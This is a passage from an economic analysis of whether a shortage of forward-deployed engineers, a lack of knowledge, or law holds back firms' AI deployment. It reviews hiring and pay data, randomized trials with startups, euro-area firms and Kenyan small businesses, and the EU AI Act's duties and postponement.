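| LinkUp | Past year | More than 15-fold | Not given |
| LinkedIn | 2023 to 2025 | 42-fold, including similar roles | About 9,000 jobs created worldwide |

Indeed's 729% increase amounts to 4,687 extra postings. That is a tiny part of the US market, which has well over a million software developers, but it matters a great deal to the few companies competing for the same people.

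Some of the growth also comes from renaming existing jobs. LeadDev's *The rise of the forward-deployed engineer (FDE)* (2026) observes that the job title is spreading faster than any clear definition of it, and that Palantir calls most copies of the role "a half measure". A company that used to advertise for an implementation consultant may now advertise for a forward-deployed engineer to do much the same work. Nobody has published how many of the 5,330 postings are renamed jobs.

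The wider market for programmers is less tight. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, found that American postings for software developers rose almost 15% between February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, and June 2026, while all postings fell 7%. But developer postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in the year to May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title for 37%.

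Employers want experienced people who know AI, while the market for other developers remains weak. The rush should ease fairly soon if an ordinary developer can learn to install AI systems in a few months, because there are plenty of them to recruit, but not if the work takes ten years of experience.

### Pay and the time it takes to hire

Lightcast puts the median advertised salary for a forward-deployed engineer at more than $188,000, about 30% above the roughly $145,000 for a software engineer. Paraform's *Forward-Deployed Engineers* (2026) reports similar base salaries, between $150,000 and $217,000, for jobs on the company's recruiting site.

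Part of the premium would exist even without a shortage, because the jobs are mostly senior, involve a lot of travel, and are often at AI companies that pay everyone well. Blank and Stigler's test requires knowing whether pay for these engineers has risen faster than pay for comparable engineers, but the Lightcast figures are for a single date. If the premium had risen from 10% to 30% in a year, that would be good evidence of a shortage, while a premium that had been 30% all along would only show that the job is harder or less pleasant.

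*The AI-Native Builder Report 2026* (2026), from Christian & Timbers, a firm that recruits executives and senior engineers, gives much higher figures. Its benchmark for engineers from Palantir and the leading AI laboratories is $620,000 a year in salary, bonus and shares. This benchmark is hard to reconcile with the firm's own tables. The report places it at the upper end of the range for senior engineers, but the lowest package it lists for a senior engineer, at companies with 2,000 to 5,000 employees, is $668,000. Its chart also compares the $620,000, which is total pay, with ranges for base salary alone. The data come from the firm's own searches, and employers seldom pay a search firm unless a job is hard to fill.

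The best available figure on vacancies comes from the same report, which found that hiring senior engineers who design products around AI from the start takes at least 54 days longer than hiring comparable senior engineers. Arrow and Capron's theory of dynamic shortage predicts such persistent vacancies. But these engineers aren't quite the same group as forward-deployed engineers, and employers cause part of the delay themselves. Christian & Timbers found that companies that complete the hiring process within four weeks succeed with candidates about three times as often as slower ones.

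The report also puts demand for such engineers at 3.4 times supply. The accompanying chart sets both demand and supply at 100 in early 2023, so the figure probably means that the ratio of demand to supply is 3.4 times what it was then, not that two in three jobs must stay empty. That would fit a shortage, but also a market that started with too many candidates.

On balance, pay and vacancies suggest a dynamic shortage of a small group of experienced people. They don't yet show how long the shortage will last, or whether firms outside the AI industry feel it.

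### Where the figure of 2,000 comes from

The most widely repeated estimate of how many people can do the job comes from the same search firm. In July 2026 it announced that about 17,000 forward-deployed engineers work in the United States, but only about 2,000 of them can consistently turn AI into measurable returns. Christian & Timbers' *Elite AI Engineer Shortage Fuels Fortune 500 ROI Shortfall* defines this "elite" as engineers who have repeatedly put AI into regular use at large companies, with documented results. Jeff Christian, the firm's founder, concluded that companies have a talent problem, not an AI problem.

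A rough calculation shows how much the number of qualified engineers affects how long firms would wait for a project. The support assistant in the earlier example took eight months of engineering. At that rate, 17,000 engineers could complete about 25,500 projects a year, enough to give each of the roughly 54,000 US firms with 250 or more employees one project in about two years. If only 2,000 engineers could do the work, they would complete 3,000 projects a year and take 18 years to reach every firm.

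The firm's researchers identified the 17,000 from LinkedIn profiles, professional networks and records of past deployments. They estimated the size of the elite by two methods and report that both gave essentially the same result. At least one method used an analysis of about 300 engineers. Even if those 300 had been a random sample, the true number could be anywhere from about 1,400 to 2,600, and people who agree to talk to a recruiter are unlikely to be a random sample.

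A bigger problem is that the definition judges engineers by their customers' results. Fewer than one in five of the companies in the study reported a meaningful return from AI. Suppose all 17,000 engineers were equally good, each had finished three projects, and each project had a one-in-five chance of a documented return whatever the engineer did. By luck alone, about 10% of them, or almost 1,800 people, would have succeeded at least twice, which is close to the firm's estimate.

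The best engineers are surely worth more than the rest, but the figure can't measure how much more, because it would be low whenever most AI projects fail, for any reason. A very good engineer would miss the elite if the customer never reorganised its work or never measured the result. Christian & Timbers then cites the small elite to explain why so few companies get returns, which is circular.

The firm also projects that demand for forward-deployed engineers will rise by about 2,100% by the end of 2026, but it gives no starting point. If demand meant the number of engineers employed, that number would have to grow from 17,000 to 374,000. The firm's more modest estimate is that the new ventures need 8,500 to 10,000 engineers beyond those in public job postings. This is plausible, since Microsoft alone plans for 6,000, though many of them already work there.

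Christian & Timbers earns its fees by finding these engineers, so it benefits when employers believe that they are rare and that finding them takes a specialist. Its estimate of 2,000 may still be right, but nobody without such an interest has produced a similar one. Washington Technology's *A subset of the tech talent supply crunch to watch out for* (2026) repeats the number for readers who work for government contractors. It names the firm as the source and quotes a co-founder, but doesn't mention the firm's interest in the number.

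### An older argument against a skills gap

Critics of claims that AI talent is scarce often cite researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who found little evidence of a large and urgent gap in AI skills. Tech Brew's *The perceived AI “talent gap” may not be so big or urgent* reported the finding on 26 April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, and began with the many surveys in which firms call hiring the biggest barrier to AI. According to CSET's online summary, any shortage was probably limited to a few specialised roles such as research scientists, while enough people were training as software developers and data scientists for supply to catch up soon.

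CSET's figures are too broad to be of much use in judging the present rush. *The U.S. AI Workforce* counts 54 occupations, technical and non-technical, which together made up about 9% of American employment in 2019, or about 14 million people. All 17,000 forward-deployed engineers would be roughly 0.1% of that group, so even a severe shortage of them would not show up in the totals. CSET now warns that common ways of counting AI workers either include too many loosely related jobs or miss new technical work, and it has built a narrower measure from job advertisements.

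The reasoning has held up better than the numbers. Trouble with hiring doesn't prove that the country has too few people who could learn the work. David Autor, an economist at MIT, made this point to Tech Brew, noting that new surgeons and nuclear engineers take five to ten years to train, whereas most AI tools don't require years of study. He was speaking of the tools of 2021, but the two French newcomers who learned enough to build a working assistant in about 50 hours suggest that his point still holds for simple systems, though it may not for a bank's customer-support agents.

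### Do the billions show that people are scarcer than money?

The hiring can be read as evidence that a shortage of engineers is the main brake on AI deployment. The suppliers have the best models and can raise money on a scale that few other industries can match. They are also best placed to see where customers get stuck, since more than a million businesses have adopted OpenAI's products alone. If customers lacked money, the suppliers could lend to them or cut prices, and if models were too weak, they could put everything into better ones. Instead, they chose to pay for people who install AI. In a joint announcement published by Blackstone (2026), its president, Jon Gray, described the venture with Anthropic as a way to relieve "one of the most significant bottlenecks to enterprise AI adoption" by increasing the number of skilled implementers.

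This spending is better evidence than a survey, because the suppliers are risking their own money. But it doesn't show that engineers are the main brake, or even that money is plentiful. Tunguz reports that investors in OpenAI's Deployment Company have a minimum return of 17.5%. If that is a yearly rate, it is close to what a lender would want for a risky unsecured loan, and far above what borrowers with solid assets pay. On these terms, capital for installing AI is available but expensive. Microsoft's $2.5 billion is only about 1.5% of its planned capital spending for 2026. Engineers cost much less than data centres, so the small share doesn't prove that Microsoft thinks they matter less, but the sum is far from a bet on engineers over everything else.

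The suppliers may also be giving investment firms a share of these ventures to gain customers. Firms that invested in the Deployment Company own or back more than 2,000 businesses, and Blackstone has about 275 companies in its portfolio. Anthropic's partners expect these companies to be among the venture's first customers. An owner who sits on the board can tell a manufacturer to start an AI project, which an engineer can't do. If the problem were only a lack of engineers, OpenAI and Anthropic could have hired them without giving up a share. Their choice of partners suggests that many customers also need prompting to start AI projects.

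Suppliers can also send engineers to customers as a form of marketing. In the rule for when a firm deploys, a supplier that provides free engineers pays L, the cost of expert labour, and hopes to earn it back through M, the fees. Lane Shelton of Directions on Microsoft told Foley that Microsoft did this when it moved customers to its cloud, treating "free deployment" as the cost of winning them.

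The supplier profits from the exchange only if the customer uses enough computing afterwards. Suppose five engineers stay for 45 days, at a cost to the supplier of $20,000 a month each, including overheads, or $150,000 in total. A customer that then runs 10,000 agent tasks a month, at the $4.30 a task estimated earlier, pays $43,000 a month in fees. If half of that is profit, the supplier recovers its costs in about seven months. It would never recover them from the support assistant, which brings in $50 a month. So suppliers have reason to send subsidised engineers to heavy users of computing, even if the engineers would do more good elsewhere.

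Customers may find it hard to switch suppliers later. Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* warns that moving to another platform gets more expensive as data and working routines build up around the first. Tunguz, who invests in software companies, sees this as the appeal of the approach, because a team trained on one lab's methods won't volunteer to learn a rival's. Amazon and Microsoft deny any such aim. Amazon promises to leave customers able to run and extend their systems alone, and Microsoft promises a choice of models from several companies. Customers can judge these promises when their contracts come up for renewal.

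Small firms gain little from this hiring in either case. Tunguz, in *What happens when technology evolves faster than your sales process can adapt?*, argues that an embedded engineer costs more than they bring in on contracts of $100,000 or less. A vendor can't profitably assign an engineer who costs $200,000 to a customer who pays $10,000. The French laboratory's whole project took about $7,000 of staff time.

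### Engineers or people who know the business

Even if the ventures respond to a shortage, the scarce people may not be LLM engineers. Microsoft says Frontier Company goes beyond forward-deployed engineering by adding industry knowledge and experience of managing change. Anchala wants candidates with a "decent" grasp of AI tools and "decent technical chops", but stresses curiosity and the ability to talk to customers. An employer who couldn't find programmers would not set these requirements. A speaker at a 2026 conference for AI engineers said that companies often train consultants in engineering, or engineers in dealing with clients, because people already good at both are harder to find (organiser's summary, AI Engineer 2026).

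Forrester reports that early in 2026 Uber sent 30 of its engineers who were best at using AI to sit with staff in finance, legal and human resources. They watched the work for two weeks at a time, because the head of technology, Praveen Neppalli Naga, thought that diagrams and documents didn't show how staff did it. Over two months they formed 16 teams. One financial report that used to take two days now takes 10 minutes, and dividing up the budget for 150 cities takes 30 minutes instead of 15 hours.

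Uber already had the engineers, but until then they hadn't known the finance department's work, and Uber hadn't decided to send them there. This supports the view that the mapping problem was the obstacle at Uber. However, few firms have 30 strong AI engineers to spare, and a furniture maker would lack the engineers too. Forrester, which sells advice on such questions, reports only the successes, so the results are probably better than a typical team would get.

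JC Christian, who runs the search firm's AI practice, expressed a similar view about aerospace and defence to Washington Technology. He said the people those companies want most may not install much themselves, but build relationships with government buyers. By that standard, the "elite" includes people whose main skill is not engineering.

### How quickly supply can grow

Employers disagree about how long it takes to become a forward-deployed engineer. At Ode, most of the staff have advanced degrees and at least ten years of practical experience, according to Hellman & Friedman (2026). Salesforce plans a team of 1,000 and gives them a six-week introductory course, according to the software consultancy HatchWorks. The course presumably teaches experienced engineers how to use Salesforce's products. Even so, Salesforce wouldn't plan a team of 1,000 if it could recruit from only 2,000 people.

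Many employers have begun to retrain staff. The Indian IT company LTM plans to train more than 1,000 engineers in AI, some of them for this role. Business Today (2026) cautions that such programmes take time and that an ordinary software engineer can't move straight into the job. The consultancy Cognizant wants 5,000 certified engineers. Gergely reports in *Forward deployed engineering heats up again* that Google Cloud has made its interviews for the role much simpler. We would expect this change from an employer that had been asking for too much.

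JC Christian's remedy is to put junior engineers under experienced ones. If each of the 2,000 led a team of five or six on Amazon's 45-day schedule, they would complete about 16,000 projects a year rather than the 3,000 calculated earlier. That would be enough for one project at each of the 54,000 large firms in under three and a half years. Each junior would take part in three projects within five months, though finding out whether they paid off would take longer.

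Customers can also learn to do the work. Meurer, a former employee, told the conference for AI engineers that Palantir helped Airbus teach thousands of its engineers to build on Palantir's software. According to AI Engineer's summary, this is her own account, not a measured result. No one seems to have measured the effect of retraining, for example by comparing people's work on a real deployment before and after a course. The programmes show that employers expect the supply of engineers to grow in response to demand, but they could be wrong.

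### Agents as a substitute for scarce engineers

AI agents could increase supply faster than any course by writing the integration code themselves. Amazon makes the strongest claim, saying that its new organisation cuts deployments "from months to days" by using agents at every stage while engineers check and direct them. Amazon gives no figures for comparable projects done without agents, and its standard project still needs five or six engineers for about 45 days. The National Football League, one of the first customers, describes a launch "in just weeks". Palantir now sells an agent called AI FDE for similar work, and others are building agents that would let one engineer look after several customers.

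The two tests described earlier suggest a division of labour between language models and people. The models merged data sources in about a tenth of the time people took, but at Oracle they often failed to find out what the customer needed.

If agents had cut the IT work on the French laboratory's project from 50 hours to five, the total would have fallen from 70 hours to 25, and the same people could complete nearly three times as many projects. But people who know the laboratory would still do 20 of those 25 hours, and better coding agents would reduce that very little. As agents improve, a shortage of LLM engineers increasingly becomes a shortage of people who know the business and have time for the project.

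Job advertisements don't yet show agents replacing engineers. Developer postings have risen since Claude Code appeared, although Indeed's researchers stress that the timing doesn't prove a connection. By making programming cheaper, agents may make more projects worth starting, which would increase the need for senior people to run them. That would explain why most of the growth is in senior roles, and it would make the shortage last longer than the agents' speed suggests.

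None of the four suppliers has published a comparison between customers that received engineers and similar customers that asked for them and had to wait. The suppliers choose which customers to help, and the firms they choose are probably the ones most likely to succeed. Without such a comparison, their results can't be used to separate the effect of the engineers' expertise from the effect of choosing promising customers.

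## Two experiments that gave firms knowledge rather than money

If researchers choose at random which firms get help, the two groups should be alike at the start, so any later gap too large for chance must come from the help. Two large experiments in 2025 used this method to test the effect of knowledge about AI. In one, researchers showed some startups how other companies had reorganised around AI. In the other, they told some firms across the euro area how many of their competitors had invested in it. Neither experiment gave one group more money than the other.

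### What the startups learned

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) covers 515 companies in the AI Founder Sprint, a three-month online programme at the business school INSEAD. The median company had four people. In *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, a detailed blog summary of the paper, Buteau reports that just over half had already launched a product, slightly more had customers, and about a third had revenue.

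Every company received about $25,000 worth of credits and tools from suppliers such as Google Cloud and OpenAI. All could also pitch to investors and attend a weekly three-hour technical class on subjects such as retrieval and AI agents. The two groups differed in what they studied at a one-hour weekly workshop. The 260 companies in the comparison group studied general topics, such as describing their ideal customer and testing a business idea. The 255 companies in the case-study group studied how particular firms had reorganised their work around AI, with diagrams of the work before and after.

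Nielsen describes four of the cases. FazeShift automated all eight steps of collecting money owed by customers, which clerks had done by moving data between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. People then handled only the exceptions. The founder of Ryz Labs gave one product description to several AI coding tools and tested the three resulting versions with users. Gamma let a single product manager release features that used to need a team, but had to add the task of checking the AI's output. Ranger first sold software testing as a manual service, then automated the steps it found to be routine, which let it delay raising outside money.

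These examples show why it matters where a firm uses AI. If a process has eight equal steps and AI doubles the speed of one, the whole process takes about 6% less time. Automating seven of the eight would cut the time by almost 90%, but a manager who asks each employee how AI could speed up their own task may never see that option. Kim and colleagues coined the term "mapping problem" for this difficulty and expected companies to search more widely after seeing how others had solved it.

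### What the workshops changed

| Outcome | Case-study group against comparison group |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 44% more (8.8 per company against 6.1) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Won paying customers | 18% more likely (11 percentage points) |
| Launched a product | 4.7 percentage points more likely |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less (about $220,000) |
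| Demand for staff | No change |

The extra tasks were nearly all internal, such as building the product or a financial model. Both groups did about the same amount of selling and talking to investors.

An 11-point gain that is also an 18% gain means about 61% of the comparison group and 72% of the case-study group had paying customers. With groups of this size, the rough margin of error on that gap is 8 points either way, so the true gain could be anywhere from 3 to 19 points. By the same calculation, the 4.7-point gain in product launches could easily be chance. Adjusting for where each company started would narrow both ranges somewhat.

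The revenue figure is harder to interpret because the largest gains were at the 90th percentile and above. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 of every 100 comparison companies average $1,000 in revenue and the other 10 average $40,000. If the workshops raise those averages to $1,100 and $83,000, total revenue is 1.9 times as high, but a typical company gains $100. Only about 25 companies in each group are in the top tenth, so chance results at a few of them could change the ratio a lot.

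The workshops may not have increased the number of companies with revenue. In *The Mapping Problem*, the blogger thinkingaides mentions a chart in the paper showing revenue at 48.1% of companies in the comparison group and 46.6% in the case-study group. If the chart shows the end of the programme, the whole revenue gain came from companies that earned more, which fits its concentration at the top. The chart's figures fit less well with the 11-point gain in paying customers, who should bring in revenue, so the chart may show a different date or a narrower measure.

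Kim, Kim and Koning (2025), in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, registered their research plan on the day the programme began. The plan named three main outcomes: the number of AI uses, an index of progress that included having customers, and survival six months after the programme. Revenue, tasks and capital were secondary. Researchers who measure many outcomes will find some large gaps by chance, so the results for AI uses and customers deserve more confidence than the one for revenue. The paper came out in March 2026, too early to report on survival.

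Even the count of AI uses has a weakness, because founders reported their own uses each week, and those in the case-study group had been told throughout the programme to look for more. Independent reviewers removed duplicates and invalid entries, but they couldn't correct for founders who had become more eager to mention small uses. One use thinkingaides found in the paper was drafting an accelerator application, which isn't part of running the business. The researchers also counted tasks without measuring how well the companies did them.

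Dropouts are probably a smaller problem. The registration lists 585 companies and the paper analyses 515, but Buteau reports that only 1.6% left during the study, at similar rates in both groups, so most of the missing 70 presumably never took part.

### Knowing where to use AI

Both groups had the same technical classes, so differences in technical training can't explain why one did better. The case-study group gained from knowing where AI could be useful. The workshops raised V, the value of a project in the rule for when a firm deploys, or at least led founders to projects with a higher V.

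*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, goes further and reports the conclusion that neither the cost of the technology nor a lack of skills blocks gains from AI. Koning, one of the researchers, co-founded a lab at the institute. The conclusion doesn't follow for most firms, because every company in the experiment already had free tools and three hours of technical training a week. The case studies worked in companies that could build what they had learned about. In a furniture maker with no programmer, the same case studies might produce a good idea that nobody could carry out.

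A fuller test would have used four groups: technical classes only, case studies only, both, and neither. It would have shown whether case studies help firms without technical skills, and whether technical training alone has any effect. Kim and colleagues had only two of these groups, so they could not measure the value of engineering skill.

The researchers have some indirect evidence on whether engineering skill was scarce among these companies. If it was, those with technically trained founders should have benefited more from the case studies, since they could act on them faster. According to thinkingaides, they did not. But an experiment of this size would miss quite large differences. When the sample is split in half, a gap between the halves of less than about 16 points in the effect on winning customers is hard to tell from chance. The researchers found one larger gap, of 19.6 points,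 in favour of companies that had no customers at the start. That is unsurprising, because the measure was whether a company had any customers, so those that already did couldn't improve on it.

The paper also estimates that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. This restates the revenue ratio as a rate per use, since the case-study group had 2.7 more uses and 26% compounded 2.7 times is about 1.9. The estimate also assumes that the workshops raised revenue only through the uses that founders reported, but a founder who copied Ranger's business model might have earned more for other reasons.

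### Whether knowledge replaced money

The fall in outside capital sought is the most interesting result on whether expertise can replace money. The drop of 39.5%, or $220,000, implies that firms in the comparison group wanted about $560,000 on average and those in the case-study group about $340,000. If founders can do with AI what they would otherwise have paid for, knowledge has partly replaced capital. According to the Harvard institute, one startup in the programme built a system to classify tenders, check compliance and price bids without hiring any technical staff, and went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue. This is a hand-picked success, but it shows how knowledge could replace capital.

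The registered measure of capital demand was how much founders expected to need, not how much they raised or spent. The workshops may have changed those expectations directly, because the lesson of the Ranger case was that a company can wait before raising money. A founder who had just heard this might give a lower estimate without having saved anything yet. Founders in the case-study group expected to need less capital on average, but the group's most successful companies raised more investment than their counterparts.

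All the companies also had $25,000 in credits and tools, which covered much of what a small company would spend on AI. The result shows that knowledge can reduce the need for further money once somebody else has paid for the computing. The workshops raised deployment, which meets half of the test for a binding constraint. The other half is whether money would have raised it as much, and the experiment can't show that because no group received cash instead of workshops.

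### How far startups speak for other firms

The companies had applied to a programme about AI, and the median one already had about three uses for it, whereas most firms in the EU have never considered AI. A company of four can also reorganise its work quickly, while an older firm has to change job descriptions, software and habits. In the study of US manufacturing described earlier, older plants had the largest early losses from AI. According to a summary of that research in SIOE's conference programme *AI, Technology, and Work* (2026), startups aiming for growth did particularly well. On this evidence, an ordinary firm would probably gain less from the same workshops, and more slowly.

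There is also reason to expect the opposite, because an ordinary firm starts with fewer uses for AI and so has more to find, and it already has customers and revenue that AI could help with. Trade & Industry Development reports a survey of American small businesses in which 41% said it was unclear how AI applied to them and 41% cited a skills gap. Case studies could help the first group, whose difficulty is close to the mapping problem, but the second answer suggests that many firms would need something else as well.

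An experiment with much more ordinary businesses found no average gain. Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested an AI adviser with small business owners in Kenya. According to the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the 640 owners ran businesses such as food stalls, farms and car washes, and 80% had never used generative AI. From May to November 2023, half of the owners could send questions over WhatsApp to the adviser, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The other half received an online guide to business training.

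There was no average effect, but owners whose businesses were already doing well gained just over 15%, while those doing badly lost about 8%. Both groups used the adviser, but the owners doing badly asked for help with harder problems. The researchers found this by reading the messages afterwards, so it is a possible explanation that the experiment didn't test. GPT-4 is old by now, and a current model might give better advice on hard problems. Still, the result suggests that access to AI isn't enough for a small firm, and that it matters which tasks the owner uses it for. The result also differs from the startup experiment, in which companies that were further ahead at the start did not gain more.

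*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) provides another check on whether the choice of task matters, this time within a single trade. It reports field experiments that put generative AI into different parts of an online retailer's sales process. The effect on sales ranged from nothing detectable to 16.3%, depending on how much AI added to what the firm already did at that point. Customers did not return more products or give lower ratings. A retailer that tried AI only where it added nothing could reasonably conclude that AI doesn't work, even if its engineers had done excellent work.

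### Telling firms what their competitors do

The ECB experiment tested a much smaller piece of knowledge on a wider range of firms. *Innovation without borders?*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, reports the experiment, which they added to the ECB's survey for the last quarter of 2025. Their sample is 3,316 firms in 12 euro-area countries, more than half with fewer than 15 employees.

Interviewers asked each manager to guess what percentage of firms in the same country and sector, and of about the same size, had invested in AI by June 2025. They then asked for the same guess about Germany, France and Italy. Right after that, a randomly chosen half of the managers heard the actual percentages, taken from an earlier round of the survey. All the managers then predicted how many competitors would invest over the next 12 months and what share of their own firm's investment would go to AI.

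Most managers had guessed too low. They underestimated investment among domestic competitors by 14 points on average, though Ferrando and colleagues, who describe the same experiment, put the error at about 18 points. Managers who heard the true figures expected 27.9% of domestic competitors to invest in the coming year, while those who did not hear them expected 23.6%. The informed managers also planned to put 10.1% of their own investment into AI, compared with 8.3% for the others. This 1.8-point gap is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), and the p-value implies the true effect is probably between 0.7 and 2.9 points.

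Each extra percentage point of domestic competitors that a firm expected to invest in AI raised its own planned AI share by 0.57 points, while beliefs about Germany, France and Italy had no reliable effect. Baumann and colleagues offer two explanations. Managers may worry about falling behind competitors, or they may take investment by similar firms as a sign that AI is worth having. The response was stronger where the domestic market had many competitors and foreign rivals were less of a threat, which favours the first explanation without ruling out the second.

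Under either explanation, managers changed their minds about what a project was worth but learned nothing about how to build one. If the first is right, they had ignored part of V, the loss from being the only firm in the trade without AI. If the second is right, they had underestimated V. A lack of engineers can't explain why so many firms were wrong about their competitors.

The extra spending is small. A firm that invests €200,000 a year would spend €3,600 more on AI, enough for about a week of an engineer's time at the $15,000 a month assumed earlier. But the information took less than a minute to read out. Baumann and colleagues suggest that publishing adoption rates could be a cheap way to raise investment, and that financial incentives alone may not be enough.

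### Why plans are weaker evidence than deeds

The managers could state a planned share without committing to it. They gave their answers a few minutes after an interviewer told them that more competitors were investing than they had thought, and some may have raised the number to avoid sounding backward. Others may have been influenced by hearing a larger percentage just before naming their own.

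The results suggest that neither of these is the whole explanation. If managers were just reacting to a larger number, the figures for foreign firms should have raised their plans too. The effect was also concentrated among the managers who had underestimated their competitors most, as you would expect if they had learned something.

But a manager who sincerely plans to spend more on AI may then find no engineer, no budget or no useful project. A shortage of engineers would appear at that point, after the plan and before the deployment, because a manager can raise a planned share whether or not there is anyone to hire. So the experiment is good evidence that firms lack information, but it can't show that they have the skills to act on it. *Innovation Across Borders*, the experiment's registration, mentions a follow-up survey and a match with the firms' accounts only as possibilities.

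In a German experiment reported in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff gave randomly chosen firms in a large survey information about measured productivity gains from AI and about adoption in their industry. Their beliefs about AI's potential rose. A year later, they were more likely to have adopted AI if the person who had answered the survey had a lot of say in the firm's decisions. This makes sense, because someone without that authority would have to pass the information on to the people who decide before it could change anything.

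Menkhoff's result shows that information can change behaviour as well as stated intentions. But it covers only adoption, which may not require an engineer. For systems that do require one, there is still no evidence that plans prompted by information lead to deployment.

Firms elsewhere seem to have the same gap in their knowledge. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) report that most of the about 3,000 firms in a Bank of Italy survey substantially underestimated how many competitors used AI and robots.

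### Trials of training, advice and subsidies

To answer this question, an experiment would give some small firms money for AI and others expert help, and compare both with firms that got nothing. London came fairly close with "Grow with AI", a trial in retail and hospitality. As Valero, Riom and Oliveira Cunha explain in *Lessons from the implementation and evaluation of the Greater London Authority...*, one group of firms could attend events to meet suppliers, another got a caseworker and a voucher, and a third received only written information. The first two groups each did more towards adopting AI than the third, but the organisers recruited too few firms to measure an effect reliably.

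The difficulty of recruiting is mild evidence about what firms want, because hospitality firms that knew what they needed from AI and lacked only an adviser or some cash should have been easy to interest in an offer of both. But the organisers also had trouble running the programme, so the offer may have reached few of the right people. Because one group received advice and money together, even a larger trial with this design couldn't have separated their effects.

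Most trials that began later have not reported results. In the Czech Republic, *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs* (Pereira-Lopez, 2025) is a registered trial of AI Klub, a course of workshops in which small firms practise using tools such as ChatGPT for marketing, sales and finance. Of 307 firms that expressed interest, 168 entered the draw and 112 of those received invitations. If about half of the firms without training would use AI anyway, a trial of this size would be likely to detect an effect only if the course raised that share by roughly 20 percentage points. A finding of no effect would therefore be weak evidence that the course does not work.

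Other researchers are testing cheaper forms of help. In *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, Balmaceda and Ronconi (2025) plan to offer very small Chilean businesses a short online course that teaches bookkeeping, stock control and marketing through AI prompts. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* is the registration of a trial that gives AI tools to unregistered businesses and measures their sales, profits and use of technology. Both resemble the Kenyan trial more than the startup one because they bring AI to owners who may have little experience with it.

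The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI adoption in SMEs* is the most useful trial for separating the effect of tools from that of expertise. Firms that want to improve their use of AI attend a half-day workshop and leave with a plan suited to their business. Some then also receive generative AI tools, and some receive help carrying out the plan. Because every firm has a plan, the researchers can see whether firms get stuck for lack of tools or for lack of someone to carry the plan out. If the firms that get help deploy much more than those that get only tools, that would be the first experimental evidence that small firms that know what to do still need an expert to do it.

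## Whether law holds firms back

The two experiments changed what managers knew but did not change the law. Many European firms say the law keeps them away from AI, and they mainly blame the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The EU published the Act in July 2024 and has been applying it in stages since February 2025. If law were the main obstacle to deployment, firms should use AI least where the rules are strictest and use it more when the rules ease.

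### What the AI Act requires of a firm that only uses AI

The Act sorts AI systems by risk and puts most of the duties on the companies that supply them, with fewer on firms that only use them.

| Duty | Example | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Staff must know enough about AI to use it sensibly | Warning staff that a chatbot can make up facts | 2 February 2025 |
| No prohibited uses | Not reading employees' emotions from their faces | 2 February 2025 |
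| Openness about some AI content | Labelling a deepfake video | 2 August 2026 |
| Safeguards for high-risk uses that the Act lists | Screening job applicants, deciding who gets a loan | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Safeguards for high-risk AI inside regulated products | AI in a medical device | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

Almost every firm that uses AI has a duty to inform its staff, but the duty is light. According to European Commission guidance quoted by the AI Council at BCCI, a company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text has to tell them about specific risks, such as the model's tendency to invent facts. A breach of this duty isn't on the Act's list of offences that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

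High-risk systems carry heavier duties. A firm that uses AI to screen job applicants must follow the supplier's instructions, put a competent person in charge of overseeing the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the people affected. But few of the deployments described earlier would be high-risk. The French laboratory's assistant answers questions about procedures, and the logistics company's system reads invoices. The translation company that sped up its recruitment is an exception, because the EU classes AI systems that help to choose candidates as high-risk.

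### The postponement

In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council approved the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act. It mainly postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the whole Act should apply by August 2028. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* adds that the Omnibus simplifies some duties for smaller organisations and adds prohibitions on harmful uses, such as sexual deepfakes of people who haven't consented. Those prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026.

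One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the Act, which spares it from working out what a phrase like "appropriate human oversight" means. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards in 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on how suppliers should manage quality, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in preparation.

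The law professor Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus postponed this problem without fixing it. She seems to be right that the duties have changed little. A European Parliament press release, *AI Act* (2026), presents keeping the law's main provisions as a merit.

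In 2025, 53.6% of the firms that had considered AI told Eurostat that its legal consequences were unclear. No firm was yet subject to the high-risk duties, so the cost of those duties wasn't holding these firms back. They could have been worried about duties still to come, or about other laws.

### Cost and doubt are different obstacles

The law that affects most AI projects is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which predates the AI Act and has applied since 2018. It covers almost any use of information about identifiable people. A firm that lets a language model read customer records needs a legal basis, a contract with the model's supplier and often a written risk assessment. It also has to check where the supplier stores the data. A firm that uses a chatbot to draft a product description has to do almost none of this.

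In the rule for when a firm deploys, C is the cost of complying with the law. The earlier example put C at €10,000 and expert labour at €90,000. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* reports that the Commission wants to cut the burden of complying with its digital rules by 35% for small and medium-sized firms by 2029. That would save the firm in the example €3,500, which is less than the €10,000 it needed to break even. For a high-risk system, C could be many times larger, and the same cut might then decide whether the firm deploys.

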